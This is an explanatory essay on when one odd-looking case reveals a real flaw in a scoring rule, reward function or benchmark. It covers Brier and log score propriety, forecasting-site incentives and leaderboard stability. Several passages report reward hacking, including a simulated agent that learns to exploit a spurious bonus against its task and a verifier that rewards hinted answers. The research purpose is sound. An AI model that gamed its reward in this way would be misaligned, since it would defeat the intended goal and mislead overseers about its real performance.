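# When one bad-looking case shows a flaw in a reward function, scoring rule or benchmark

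## What does a reward function promise, and what kind of case would break the promise?

Scoring rules, reward functions and benchmarks assign numbers to forecasts, actions or answers. People use these numbers to compare forecasters and to train and rank AI systems. Critics often argue from a bad-looking case, which is a single instance whose score seems wrong, such as a wrong answer that scores above a right one. Some of these cases expose a real flaw, but others occur routinely even when the scoring works as it should. To tell them apart, we need to know what the designers promise, and most such promises are about averages.

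Suppose the true chance of rain on some day is 0.8. Forecaster A says 0.8 and forecaster B says 0.7. Each forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The day stays dry, so A's penalty is 0.8² = 0.64 and B's is 0.7² = 0.49. A gets the worse score despite stating the true chance, which looks like a fault in the rule.

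On a rainy day A would have paid 0.04 and B 0.09. To combine the two outcomes one takes the expected value, which is the average of a quantity over its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

- A: 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16
- B: 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.17

A does better in expectation, but its lead builds slowly, because B gains 0.15 on each dry day, about one day in five, and A gains 0.05 on each of the others. If the days are independent, the probability that B still has the lower total is about 0.32 after ten days and about 0.09 after a hundred. A 2004 guide from ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, treats this kind of score as significant only when averaged over a large sample of independent events.

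### The devices

The penalty in the rain example is the Brier score, which is a scoring rule: a function that scores a stated probability once the outcome is known. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, say Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

A reward function assigns a number to what an agent does in each situation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a household robot that earns 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, so cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns 4. The robot's rule for choosing what to clean is its policy. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, sometimes with later rewards discounted. Because both the policy and the surroundings may involve chance, designers judge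 a policy by its expected return. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that shift a policy towards higher expected return.

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want. The intended reward is the one they want the agent to raise, and the proxy reward is the one the computer calculates. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower, or fail to raise, the intended reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes proxy rewards as usually either formulas that a designer writes by hand or rewards that a program infers from human feedback. Inferring the reward from feedback produces a reward model. People might compare thousands of pairs of summaries and mark the better one in each. The reward model learns to give the preferred summaries higher scores, and can then score summaries that nobody has read.

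A verifier is an automatic check that passes or fails an output. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes one for multiple-choice questions. A program searches the model's response for the word "Answer" followed by a letter, and gives a score of 1 if the letter matches the stored answer and 0 if it does not. Some questions include a hint that points to an answer, and for these the verifier rewards the hinted letter. A second score, representing the intended reward, always rewards the correct letter.

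A benchmark is a shared test for comparing systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components: a learning problem, a standard dataset divided into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, one of their examples, a system has to identify handwritten digits in small grey images, and current methods get about 99.87% of them right. The score is an average over the evaluation items, so it already includes any misread digit. It estimates how the system would do on new items from the same source, provided that the evaluation data are independent of the system, that the items are independent draws from one distribution, and that there are enough of them.

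### The form of a refuting case

A single counterexample can disprove a general claim. In July 2026 an AI system refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, with one counterexample, as Kurmann (2026) reported in *KI widerlegt 87 Jahre alte Mathe-Vermutung, mit einem einzigen Gegenbeispiel*. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the map. The determinant is roughly the factor by which the map stretches volume near a point. The counterexample has determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

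The counterexample had to meet the conjecture's condition that the stretching factor is the same at every point. Squaring a number also sends 2 and −2 to the same place, but its stretching factor varies from point to point, so in 87 years it gave mathematicians no reason to doubt the conjecture.

Promises about scores have the same form. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than one's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report is worse. Write S(p, q) for the expected penalty of a forecaster who reports p and believes q. Waghmare and Ziegel define a proper rule by the condition S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and every q. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) reverse the inequality in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* because they treat scores as rewards. To refute a claim that a rule is proper, one needs a belief and another report that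 has a better expected score under that belief. The dry day supplies two reports and an outcome but no belief, so, like squaring in the example above, it looks odd but falls outside the range of the claim.

One case is enough to show that the absolute penalty, which is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 0.8 and says so expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. By saying 1 instead, the same forecaster expects 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) sets as an exercise the general result that the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. Under the Brier score, a forecaster can never lower the expected penalty by reporting something other than their belief.

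JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide written by meteorologists, summarises the meteorologist Allan Murphy's distinction between a forecast's consistency and its quality. A forecast is consistent to the degree that it matches the forecaster's best judgement, and it has quality to the degree that it matches what happened. Proper scoring rules encourage consistency, whereas the dry day is evidence about quality, and weak evidence at that. A reader asked the philosopher Allen Stairs (2016) whether a Clinton victory would prove wrong a claim that Trump had a 99% chance of winning. Stairs answered that it would not, because a claim can be very improbable without being false. To an observer who did not know the true chance of rain, a dry day would favour B's forecast over A's by only three to two, the ratio of 0.3 to 0.2. It would give no evidence about whether the rule encourages honesty.

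For reward functions, the corresponding promise is that optimisation is safe, meaning that if the proxy reward ranks one policy above another, the intended reward does not rank them the other way round. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if even one pair of policies violates this. Suppose the owner of a house values cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse.

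A benchmark promises to show which of two systems is better. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a check of a 25-entry leaderboard that compared the members of each of the 300 possible pairs only on tasks that both could solve alone. The leaderboard order held in 294 pairs and reversed in six. Those six count against the claim that the leaderboard orders every pair correctly on such tasks, but not against the weaker claim that the ranking is largely stable. Single runs were much less steady, with only 79% giving the same verdict under all three random seeds, but averaging over the seeds removed most of that noise. A critic could therefore collect many inconsistent single verdicts without showing that the ranking is wrong.

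*SafetyRepro* (2026) found a more damaging kind of reversal on XSTest, a safety benchmark for language models. Changing only choices in the test software can produce any of the six possible rankings of three open-weight models. A published claim that one of these models is safer than another therefore depends on the test set-up as well as on the models.

| Promise | What it ranges over | A case that refutes it |
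|---|---|---|
| Honesty has the best expected score | Every belief and every report | A belief, and a different report that beats it in expectation |
| Optimising the proxy is safe | Every pair of policies | Two policies that the proxy reward and the intended reward rank in opposite orders |
| The ranking is fair | Every pair of systems | Two systems whose true order the benchmark reverses |

Some promises do apply to individual scores. *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (2024) requires every correct prediction to score better than every incorrect one. One correct prediction that scores no better than an incorrect one is enough to refute a claim that a rule meets this requirement. A critic who objects to a rule on these grounds also has to argue that it should meet the requirement, because calling a rule proper doesn't promise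 that it does.

### Three claims a critic may be making

Someone who points to a bad-looking case may be claiming that the score for that case is odd, that the incentive is wrong, or that harm will occur. People often move from one claim to the next, although each needs its own evidence.

A single case is enough to show that a score is odd if there is a reason to think the case deserved a different score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* goes further and defines reward hacking as occurring when some action in some situation has a proxy reward far above its true reward. This definition is too broad to be a test for bad incentives. A proxy that gives every action 100 points more than its true reward meets the definition in every situation, yet over episodes of equal length it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

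An incentive can also be wrong when no single score looks odd. Under the absolute penalty, a report nearer to the outcome always scores better, so checking the scores one at a time would reveal no problem. The reward for exaggeration shows up only in the expected scores.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a small simulated world that distinguishes odd scores from wrong incentives. An agent moves a box up or down by stepping on arrows, and its task is to move the box up. A cell at the bottom gives a spurious bonus of 5. In one version, the agent gets the most reward by using the down arrows to trigger the bonus repeatedly, which moves the box the wrong way. In another version, the agent can collect the bonus and still move the box up. The bonus is undeserved in both versions, but it gives the agent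 a reason to neglect the task only in the first.

Whether harm follows also depends on the training. Opryshko and colleagues say that a policy update induces reward hacking if it raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the intended reward. This definition concerns what a learner does, whereas hackability is a property of two reward functions. In the version with the bad incentive, a standard learning algorithm did learn to hack the reward. The researchers then added a filter to the same algorithm. For each surprising new experience, the filter forecasts how the policy would develop with and without learning from it, and discards the experience if the agent's current estimates favour the policy trained without it. With the filter, the agent performed about as well as one trained directly on the intended reward, even though the faulty reward stayed in place throughout.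 The method did need a starting set of experiences free of hacking.

Judging harm also requires a baseline. Skalse and colleagues ask whether a policy can ever get worse while improving under the proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that even if it can, we don't know whether the resulting policy is beneficial or detrimental. Suppose that life without the agent is worth 10 to its owner, and that the proxy ranks a policy worth 12 above a policy worth 15. The proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, but the owner still gains from either policy.

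*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, taken from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues, for proxies that correlate with the intended reward under a chosen reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less of the intended reward than the reference policy does. Marklund and colleagues object that the reference policy may be very good, so a policy can do worse without hurting anyone. They instead set the threshold at the value of having no agent. To measure the scale of the damage, they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In their toy example the first value is about 7.8 and the second is 0, so an agent that lowers the value to 3.9 has destroyed half of what people had to lose. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below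 the threshold, but only slightly.

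## When does one case prove that a scoring rule rewards misreporting?

One case is enough if it supplies the pair described earlier: a belief, and a report that beats honesty in expectation. Let p be the probability that a forecaster believes and q the probability that they report. (Waghmare and Ziegel's condition, given earlier, has the two letters the other way round.) For a yes-or-no question, a scoring rule consists of two functions: s(q, 1) is the penalty if the event happens, and s(q, 0) is the penalty if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected penalty is

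E(q; p) = p × s(q, 1) + (1 − p) × s(q, 0)

In this notation, a rule is proper if E(p; p) ≤ E(q; p) for every p and q, and strictly proper if it also makes the two sides equal only when q = p. A rule that gives every report a penalty of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper, because misreporting doesn't change the penalty.

### A reward that pays for exaggeration

Suppose forecasters earn a reward equal to the probability they gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide from a large forecasting website, notes that this seems a good rule at first, since forecasts closer to the truth earn more. But consider a forecaster who believes 0.7:

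- Reporting 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average.
- Reporting 1 earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 on average.

This pair is enough to prove that the rule rewards misreporting. No record of past forecasts is needed, because both averages follow from the rule itself. The reward is 1 minus the absolute penalty discussed earlier, so it has the same fault. The expected reward is (1 − p) + q(2p − 1), which rises steadily with the report q whenever the belief p is above one half. An honest report maximizes the expected reward only for forecasters who believe exactly 0, 0.5 or 1, so a defender of the rule would have to limit the claim to them.

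The same fault can also reward reporting a probability that is too low. In Metaculus's own example, a forecaster gives the probability that a fair die will land on 6. Reporting the true probability of one in six scores 0.72 on average, while reporting 5% scores 0.80.

### Why the Brier and log scores have no such pair

Under the Brier score, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is therefore

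p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

*Can you cheat the Brier score?* derives the same formula and identifies the second term as the variance of the outcome. The report q appears only in the first term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.22 for reporting 0.8 and 0.30 for reporting 1. The formula covers every belief and report, so there is no pair for which misreporting lowers the expected penalty. A critic can find wrong predictions that outscore right ones, but only by comparing scores on single outcomes instead of expected scores.

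Under the log score, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm (−ln) of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected penalty is lowest at q = p. With a belief of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.61 for an honest report and 0.76 for a report of 0.9. For a report of 1 it is infinite, because that report gives probability 0 to an outcome the forecaster thinks has a 30% chance.

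Gneiting and Raftery prove a general result that explains why both rules work. If scores are treated as rewards, an honest forecaster's expected reward can be plotted as a curve against their belief. The expected reward for reporting a fixed q is a straight line, which meets the curve at belief q because the report is honest there. A rule is strictly proper if the curve bends upwards throughout and each line touches it without crossing. Every line is then below the curve except where they touch, so misreporting always has a lower expected reward than honesty. For the Brier score, the curve is −p(1 − p) and the gap between curve and line is (q − p)². The faulty reward above also has a curve that bends upwards, but its lines cross the curve. At a belief of 0.7, the expected reward is 0.70 for reporting 1 and 0.58 for reporting honestly.

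### How averaging over time can break a proper rule

Forecasting sites often let people update their forecasts until a question resolves, so they have to combine scores from different days. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Good Judgment Open's method was improper. The site averaged the Brier score over the time until the question resolved, even if it resolved long before the planned closing date.

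In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves as no. A forecaster reports q for two weeks and 0 after that. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole average, but if it doesn't, they make up only 2 of 52 weeks. The expected penalty is

0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

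An honest report of 10% costs 0.081, and a report of 74% costs only 0.026. This is another refuting pair, and a much larger distortion is possible. If someone sees a 1% chance of an event that could happen only on the first day of a two-year question, their best report is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, because they entered 1 instead of 0.01 in their formula.)

The remedy is to weight each day by its share of the planned duration and to score the days after an early resolution as zero. Metaculus does this, and gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and losing their job immediately. If Alex passes, they still have a 5% chance of dismissal at the end of the year. Without the remedy, honest forecasts average 36 points, while forecasting 99% in the first week averages 68. With the remedy, honest forecasts average 56 points and the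 exaggerated forecast averages 48.

The remedy also produces cases that look bad. A forecaster who correctly predicts an event that happens early gets a small score, because most of the planned duration counts as zero. This puzzled so many users that Metaculus answers the question "Why did I get a small score when I was right?" in its guide. Someone who judged the two methods by their oddest individual scores could well prefer the one that rewards misreporting.

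It is less clear how much the flaw changed people's forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen show one Good Judgment Open question, on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the consensus began too high, as you would expect if forecasters followed the incentive. They doubt forecasters did this deliberately, and a single question can't rule out ordinary overestimation. The company behind the site told them it already knew of the problem and that its professional forecasters used a platform with a proper scoring rule.

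### Points for taking part

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for someone who is answering a given question and wants the best expected score. It doesn't determine whether people will answer the question, how much work they will put into it, or what they will do if they are competing for something other than a good expected score. A case can reveal a real problem with one of these without showing that the rule is improper.

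In early 2021, Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo criticized the points system of the forecasting site Metaculus. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, everyone agreed that the system was proper, but the two critics objected that it gave people the wrong incentives about whether to forecast and how hard to try. On many questions a forecaster could gain points whatever happened, so someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions could end up with more points than someone who spent an hour researching one.

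Forecasters could guarantee a gain because the points combined a log score, set to zero for a forecast of 50%, with a series of bets against the other forecasters. Metaculus describes several betting functions, including one that treats the other person's probability as a price. Suppose two people have forecast 0.2 and 0.8, and a newcomer who knows nothing about the question forecasts 0.5. In effect, the newcomer buys a ticket from the first person for 0.2 and sells one to the second for 0.8, where each ticket pays 1 if the event happens. The payouts on the tickets cancel, so the newcomer keeps 0.6 whether or not it happens. Each side bet at the other's price, so the winner of a bet gained more than the loser lost, and the site supplied the difference.

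The newcomer still has no reason to lie. Someone who believes p expects to gain p − 0.2 from the first bet by reporting anything above 0.2, and 0.2 − p by reporting anything below it. So the best report is on the same side of 0.2 as the belief, and the same holds for every other bet. Many other reports do as well as the honest one, so the bets alone are proper but not strictly proper. Adding the log score makes the honest report the only best one.

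Astral Codex Ten's claim that you could gain points "even if you were maximally wrong" needs qualifying. One of its readers posted the figures for a question on which the community forecast was 45%. Repeating that forecast gained 29 points if the event didn't happen and 1 point if it did. But a forecast of 99% lost 351 points if the event didn't happen. Under the formula that Metaculus published, a failed 99% forecast that stood throughout a question always lost at least 250 points.

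The same figures support the objection about effort. Someone who accepted the community's 45% and copied it could expect about 16 points for a few seconds' work. Someone who researched the question and concluded that the probability was 75% could expect about 37, roughly as much as copying would earn on two or three such questions. Sempere and Lawsen reached a similar view. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought that a new user could enter the top 100 within a few months just by repeating the community median. They also found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast.

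Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, defended the system in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* (2021). According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he argues that the site becomes more useful as people make more forecasts, and that a small reward for taking part encourages them to do so. Good forecasts still earn far more than careless ones. Someone who wants easy points does best by repeating the existing community forecast, which leaves that forecast unchanged.

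This defence is reasonable if the aim is to produce good combined forecasts, but it doesn't justify using the points to rank people by skill. It also depends on people who copy the community updating their forecasts. One reader pointed out that if news suddenly made an event almost certain, thousands of old copies at 35.8% would hold the average down. Sempere and Lawsen describe the same problem.

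### How Metaculus scores forecasts now

In November 2023 Metaculus replaced its points with two scores based on the log score. One of them, the Baseline score, is 100 × (log₂ P + 1) for yes-or-no questions, where P is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if it is right and −132 if it is wrong. No forecast guarantees a gain, because 50% always scores 0 and any other forecast can lose points. The score still rewards answering many questions, because an informed forecaster expects to gain on each one. Metaculus says it wanted a score that users could reliably increase with time, effort and skill.

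The Peer score is a forecaster's log score, where higher is better, minus the average log score of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100. The forecaster can't control the other forecasts, so subtracting their scores doesn't change the best report. All the Peer scores on a question add up to zero.

An individual can still make a guaranteed gain despite that total. If the other two forecasts are again 0.2 and 0.8, a newcomer who says 0.5 gets a Peer score of about +22 whether or not the event happens. The newcomer's log score is ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the average of the others is (ln 0.2 + ln 0.8) / 2 = −0.92 on either outcome. Unlike in the old system, these points come from the other forecasters. Metaculus explains that the community forecast tends to have a positive Peer score because it is better than most of the forecasts that go into it. Many tournament questions hide the community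 forecast at the start to discourage copying.

### Prizes for the top few

A proper scoring rule encourages honest reports on the assumption that forecasters want the best expected score. If prizes go only to the highest-ranked forecasters, everyone wants the best chance of finishing near the top, and misreporting their beliefs can improve that chance.

Suppose four people answer a single question, and the one with the lowest Brier penalty wins 100 dollars, with ties sharing the prize. All four believe 0.7, and the other three say so. The fourth person has these options:

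| Report | Expected penalty | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | $25 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | $70 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | $30 |

A report of 0.8 wins outright whenever the event happens. Even 0.6, which moves towards the less likely outcome, pays better on average than an honest report, because a forecaster who wins with it doesn't have to share the prize. The Brier score is still proper, but the prize isn't proportional to it.

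Real contests have more questions and more varied forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question contest, scored by Metaculus's rule, in which 30 imperfect forecasters competed against one who knew the true probabilities. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. They ran 5,000 simulations for each setting, so the sampling error is about half a percentage point. They also picked the best of many settings, so the true gains may be somewhat smaller.

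Another of their simulations used ten yes-or-no questions and compared several kinds of forecaster. The group most likely to reach the top five was skilled forecasters who answered 0% or 100% at random on the question closest to 50%. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly did worse than every other group, including the unskilled one. A random extreme answer worsens a forecaster's average score but makes their scores more variable, which helps when only an exceptional result wins anything.

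In the model used for the five-question contest, the incentive to distort any single forecast shrank considerably as the number of questions rose beyond about ten. Sempere and Lawsen therefore recommend basing prizes on many questions. They also suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, so that forecasters at every rank gain from a better score.

Metaculus now gives each tournament entrant a share of the prize money proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and nothing if the total is negative. It calls this "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. If T is a forecaster's total on the other questions and x is their score on this one, the square is

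(T + x)² = T² + 2Tx + x²

When T is large and positive, the middle term matters most, and honest reporting maximizes its expected value. The last term rewards large swings in either direction, so a forecaster with a small total may still gain by taking risks.

Competition can also discourage people from helping one another, even when they report honestly. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising it was better not to share. Where scores depend on other people's results, a forecaster could also improve their relative position by making bad forecasts from extra accounts.

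### Why scores on different questions don't compare

The term p(1 − p) in the expected Brier penalty doesn't affect what a forecaster should report, but it has a large effect on the score. It is 0.25 for an event with a true chance of 50% and 0.0475 for an event with a true chance of 5%. Suppose one forecaster answers only questions of the first kind and always gives the exact probability, while another answers only questions of the second kind and always says 15%. The first expects an average penalty of 0.25. The second expects 0.1² + 0.0475 = 0.0575, a much better score, despite always reporting three times the true chance.

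*Can you cheat the Brier score?* applies this to the Brier score of 0.072 that Aguirre gave in a podcast for Metaculus's forecasts on about 80 questions. That looks good compared with the 0.25 that someone would have scored by always saying 50%, but a rival site could beat it by asking easier questions. For example, it could ask whether SpaceX would land people on Mars before 2020, when Metaculus had asked about 2030.

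Forecasters can do the same by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average penalty of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly, because the expected penalty would be above 0.09. Any report between 30% and 70% will worsen their average whatever the outcome. A report of 60%, for instance, receives a penalty of at least 0.16.

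If two people answer the same questions, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so subtracting their expected penalties leaves only the difference between their squared errors, (q₁ − p)² − (q₂ − p)². Comparing each forecaster with the crowd on the same question has much the same effect, but forecasters still have an incentive to choose which questions they answer. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, they can beat the crowd by only 0.0025, which may lower their average lead. Ranking people by their total lead solves this, but it rewards them for copying the crowd on questions they know nothing about.

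Metaculus found a related problem when it tested rankings based on the average Peer score. The top places went to people who had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had answered barely more than 30. It finally decided that anyone who had answered fewer than 40 questions would get a score of zero for each question they were short of 40.

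## Why can a proper scoring rule rank a wrong prediction above a right one?

When there are only two possible outcomes, a forecaster who favoured the one that happened always gets a better Brier score than a forecaster who favoured the other. With three or more outcomes this can fail. *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* gives an example with three classes, which we can take to be dog, cat and fox. A picture shows a cat, and two classifiers give these probabilities:

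| Classifier | Dog | Cat | Fox | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.653 | 1.079 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.520 | 0.713 |

With several classes, the Brier penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome. (For a yes-or-no question, this sum is twice the penalty used so far.) A's penalty is 0.33² + 0.66² + 0.33² = 0.653, and B's is 0.51² + 0.51² + 0² = 0.520. B scores better under both rules even though its top choice is wrong and A's is right. B gave the true class a higher probability than A did, and correctly ruled out a fox.

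Neither classifier would gain by misreporting its probabilities, because the Brier score is strictly proper with several classes too. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 1 minus the sum of their squared probabilities. Someone who believes A's probabilities expects a penalty of 0.667 if they report them and 0.830 if they report B's instead, mainly because the penalty would then be 1.50 if the true class were fox. Someone who believes B's probabilities expects 0.500 if they report them and 0.664 if they report A's.

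A was also lucky. Suppose both classifiers are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. On pictures like this one, A's top choice will be right 34% of the time and B's 51%.

### A penalty that puts right answers first

Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, who devised the example, argue that a classifier's main purpose is to get the class right. They therefore require pointwise ordering (which they call superiority), meaning that every correct prediction must score better than every incorrect one. To meet this requirement, they add a fixed penalty whenever the top choice is wrong. With c classes, the penalty is (c − 1)/c for the Brier score and ln c for the log score, because these are the worst scores that a correct prediction can get. With three classes, the Brier penalty is 2/3, which raises B's score to 1.187.

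*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) shows that a much smaller addition is enough, because even the best wrong prediction already has a substantial Brier penalty. Suppose there are three classes, and let t be the probability given to the true class.

- **The worst right prediction scores 2/3.** No other class has a probability above t, so the squares of the other two add up to at most t(1 − t). The whole penalty is at most (1 − t)² + t(1 − t) = 1 − t. The largest of three probabilities is at least 1/3, so the penalty can't exceed 2/3, which is what a forecast of one third for each class gets.
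- **The best wrong prediction scores 1/2.** Some other class has a probability of at least t, so t is at most 1/2. If t is at least 1/3, the penalty is lowest when the rival class also has t and the remaining class has 1 − 2t. It is then (1 − t)² + t² + (1 − 2t)² = 6t² − 6t + 2, which falls as t rises and reaches 1/2 at t = 1/2. If t is below 1/3, the penalty is always above 2/3.

The addition only has to close the gap between these scores, which is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The published addition is four times as large. With an addition just above 1/6, B's penalty is about 0.687, which is worse than A's 0.653. For c classes, the gap is (c − 2)/(2c) under the Brier score and ln(c/2) under the log score. Both gaps are zero for two classes.

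The penalised rule is still strictly proper. Let λ be the added penalty. If a forecaster believes that class k has probability pₖ and their report favours k, the expected added penalty is λ(1 − pₖ). An honest report minimises this because it favours the class they think most likely. It is also the only report that minimises the expected Brier penalty.

The argument depends on how the rule treats ties. The code released with the original paper counts a tie as correct if any of the tied classes is the true one, so a forecast of one third for each class never incurs the extra penalty. Someone who believes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 expects a total penalty of 0.62 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.953 from an honest report but only 0.667 from reporting three equal probabilities. The rule is therefore improper with this treatment of ties. Counting every tie as wrong doesn't work either, because someone who believes two classes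 are equally likely could gain by reporting a slightly higher probability for one of them.

Ahmadian fixes the flaw by ordering the classes in advance and letting the earliest tied class win. The addition must then be strictly greater than 1/6. The flaw has little effect on trained networks because their outputs almost never tie exactly, but ties can occur at the start of training or in low-precision arithmetic.

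### Does the penalty help people choose a better model?

During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and often keep the one that scores best on a separate validation set. Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström tested their penalised scores on nine datasets, many of them motion-sensor readings, and reported that these scores selected checkpoints with higher macro-F1 than the ordinary scores did. The F1 for a class combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right with the share of the class's cases that the model finds. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all classes.

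According to Ahmadian, the code behind those results added the penalty to a Brier score averaged over the classes instead of summed. With 13 classes, this was equivalent to adding 12 to the summed score instead of the intended 0.92, so the result was close to a count of errors.

Ahmadian's new experiment varied the penalty deliberately. It used two sets of images with ten classes each: MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small colour pictures. For each set there were four conditions: full training data, less data, some wrong labels, and both less data and wrong labels. Ahmadian trained five models in each condition and stored their predictions on the validation set after every pass through the training data. Each version of the score then chose a checkpoint from the same stored predictions, so the penalty affected the selection but not the training. In four of the eight combinations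 the models made enough errors for the penalty to matter. The averages for these four, with the Brier score as the base, were:

| Penalty for an error | Macro-F1 on test data | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 | 0.194 |
| 0.4, the threshold for ten classes | 0.640 | 0.208 |
| 0.9, as published | 0.648 | 0.225 |
| 50 | 0.653 | 0.248 |

Macro-F1 rose with the penalty, and so did the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy. But the planned comparison between the published penalty and one just above the threshold didn't establish a difference. The published penalty was ahead by an average of 0.0036 across all eight combinations (95% interval −0.0020 to 0.0092), and five of the eight were exact ties. The two selection methods used the same trained models, so their results weren't independent. Treating every run and both methods as independent evidence would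 have given a significant result (p = 0.034).

Ahmadian later added EMNIST Balanced, an image set with 47 classes, and the rise didn't recur. Macro-F1 was 0.891 without a penalty and 0.890 with the published one, while calibration became slightly worse. This was one dataset with its full training data, whereas the informative ten-class settings all had less data, wrong labels or both. The different result may therefore not be due to the number of classes.

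The experiment also can't show whether pointwise ordering caused the rise. Ahmadian had planned to compare the penalised scores with a blend of Brier score and error rate that was supposed to lack pointwise ordering. But the blend turned out to be the penalised score multiplied by a constant, and it had pointwise ordering at every weight tested except zero.

There is little reason to expect pointwise ordering by itself to improve the choice of checkpoint, because developers compare averages. A checkpoint's average penalised score is its average Brier score plus λ times its share of errors. Suppose one checkpoint gets every picture right, but always with A's hesitant 34%. Another is right and fully confident on 90% of pictures, and makes B's mistake on the rest. Even with the published penalty of 2/3, the first averages 0.653 and the second 0.119, so the checkpoint that makes errors has a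 much better score. The penalty would have to exceed 6 to reverse their order. Someone who cares only about macro-F1 can select on it directly. In Ahmadian's five informative settings, this gave a macro-F1 of 0.701, compared with 0.685 when selecting on the ordinary Brier score.

### Can ruling out a falsehood make a forecast worse?

Philosophers use scoring rules to measure how close a person's degrees of belief, or credences, are to the truth. Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, argue that the Brier score is unsuitable for this, developing an objection that they published in 2016. Suppose that Tom, Dick or Harry committed a murder, and that a detective gives them credences of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. In fact Tom did it. The detective then finds proof that Harry is innocent, which has no bearing on the choice between Tom and Dick. The credences in Tom and Dick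 keep the same ratio and rise to 0.18 and 0.82. (Lewis and Fallis start from 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, which leads to the same problem.)

The detective has eliminated a false hypothesis and nearly doubled their credence in the true one, but their Brier penalty rises from 1.215 to 1.339. Tom's part of the penalty falls from 0.81 to 0.67, but the innocent men's part rises from 0.405 to 0.67, because squaring penalizes one large error more than two smaller ones with the same total. The log penalty depends only on the credence in Tom, and falls from 2.30 to 1.70.

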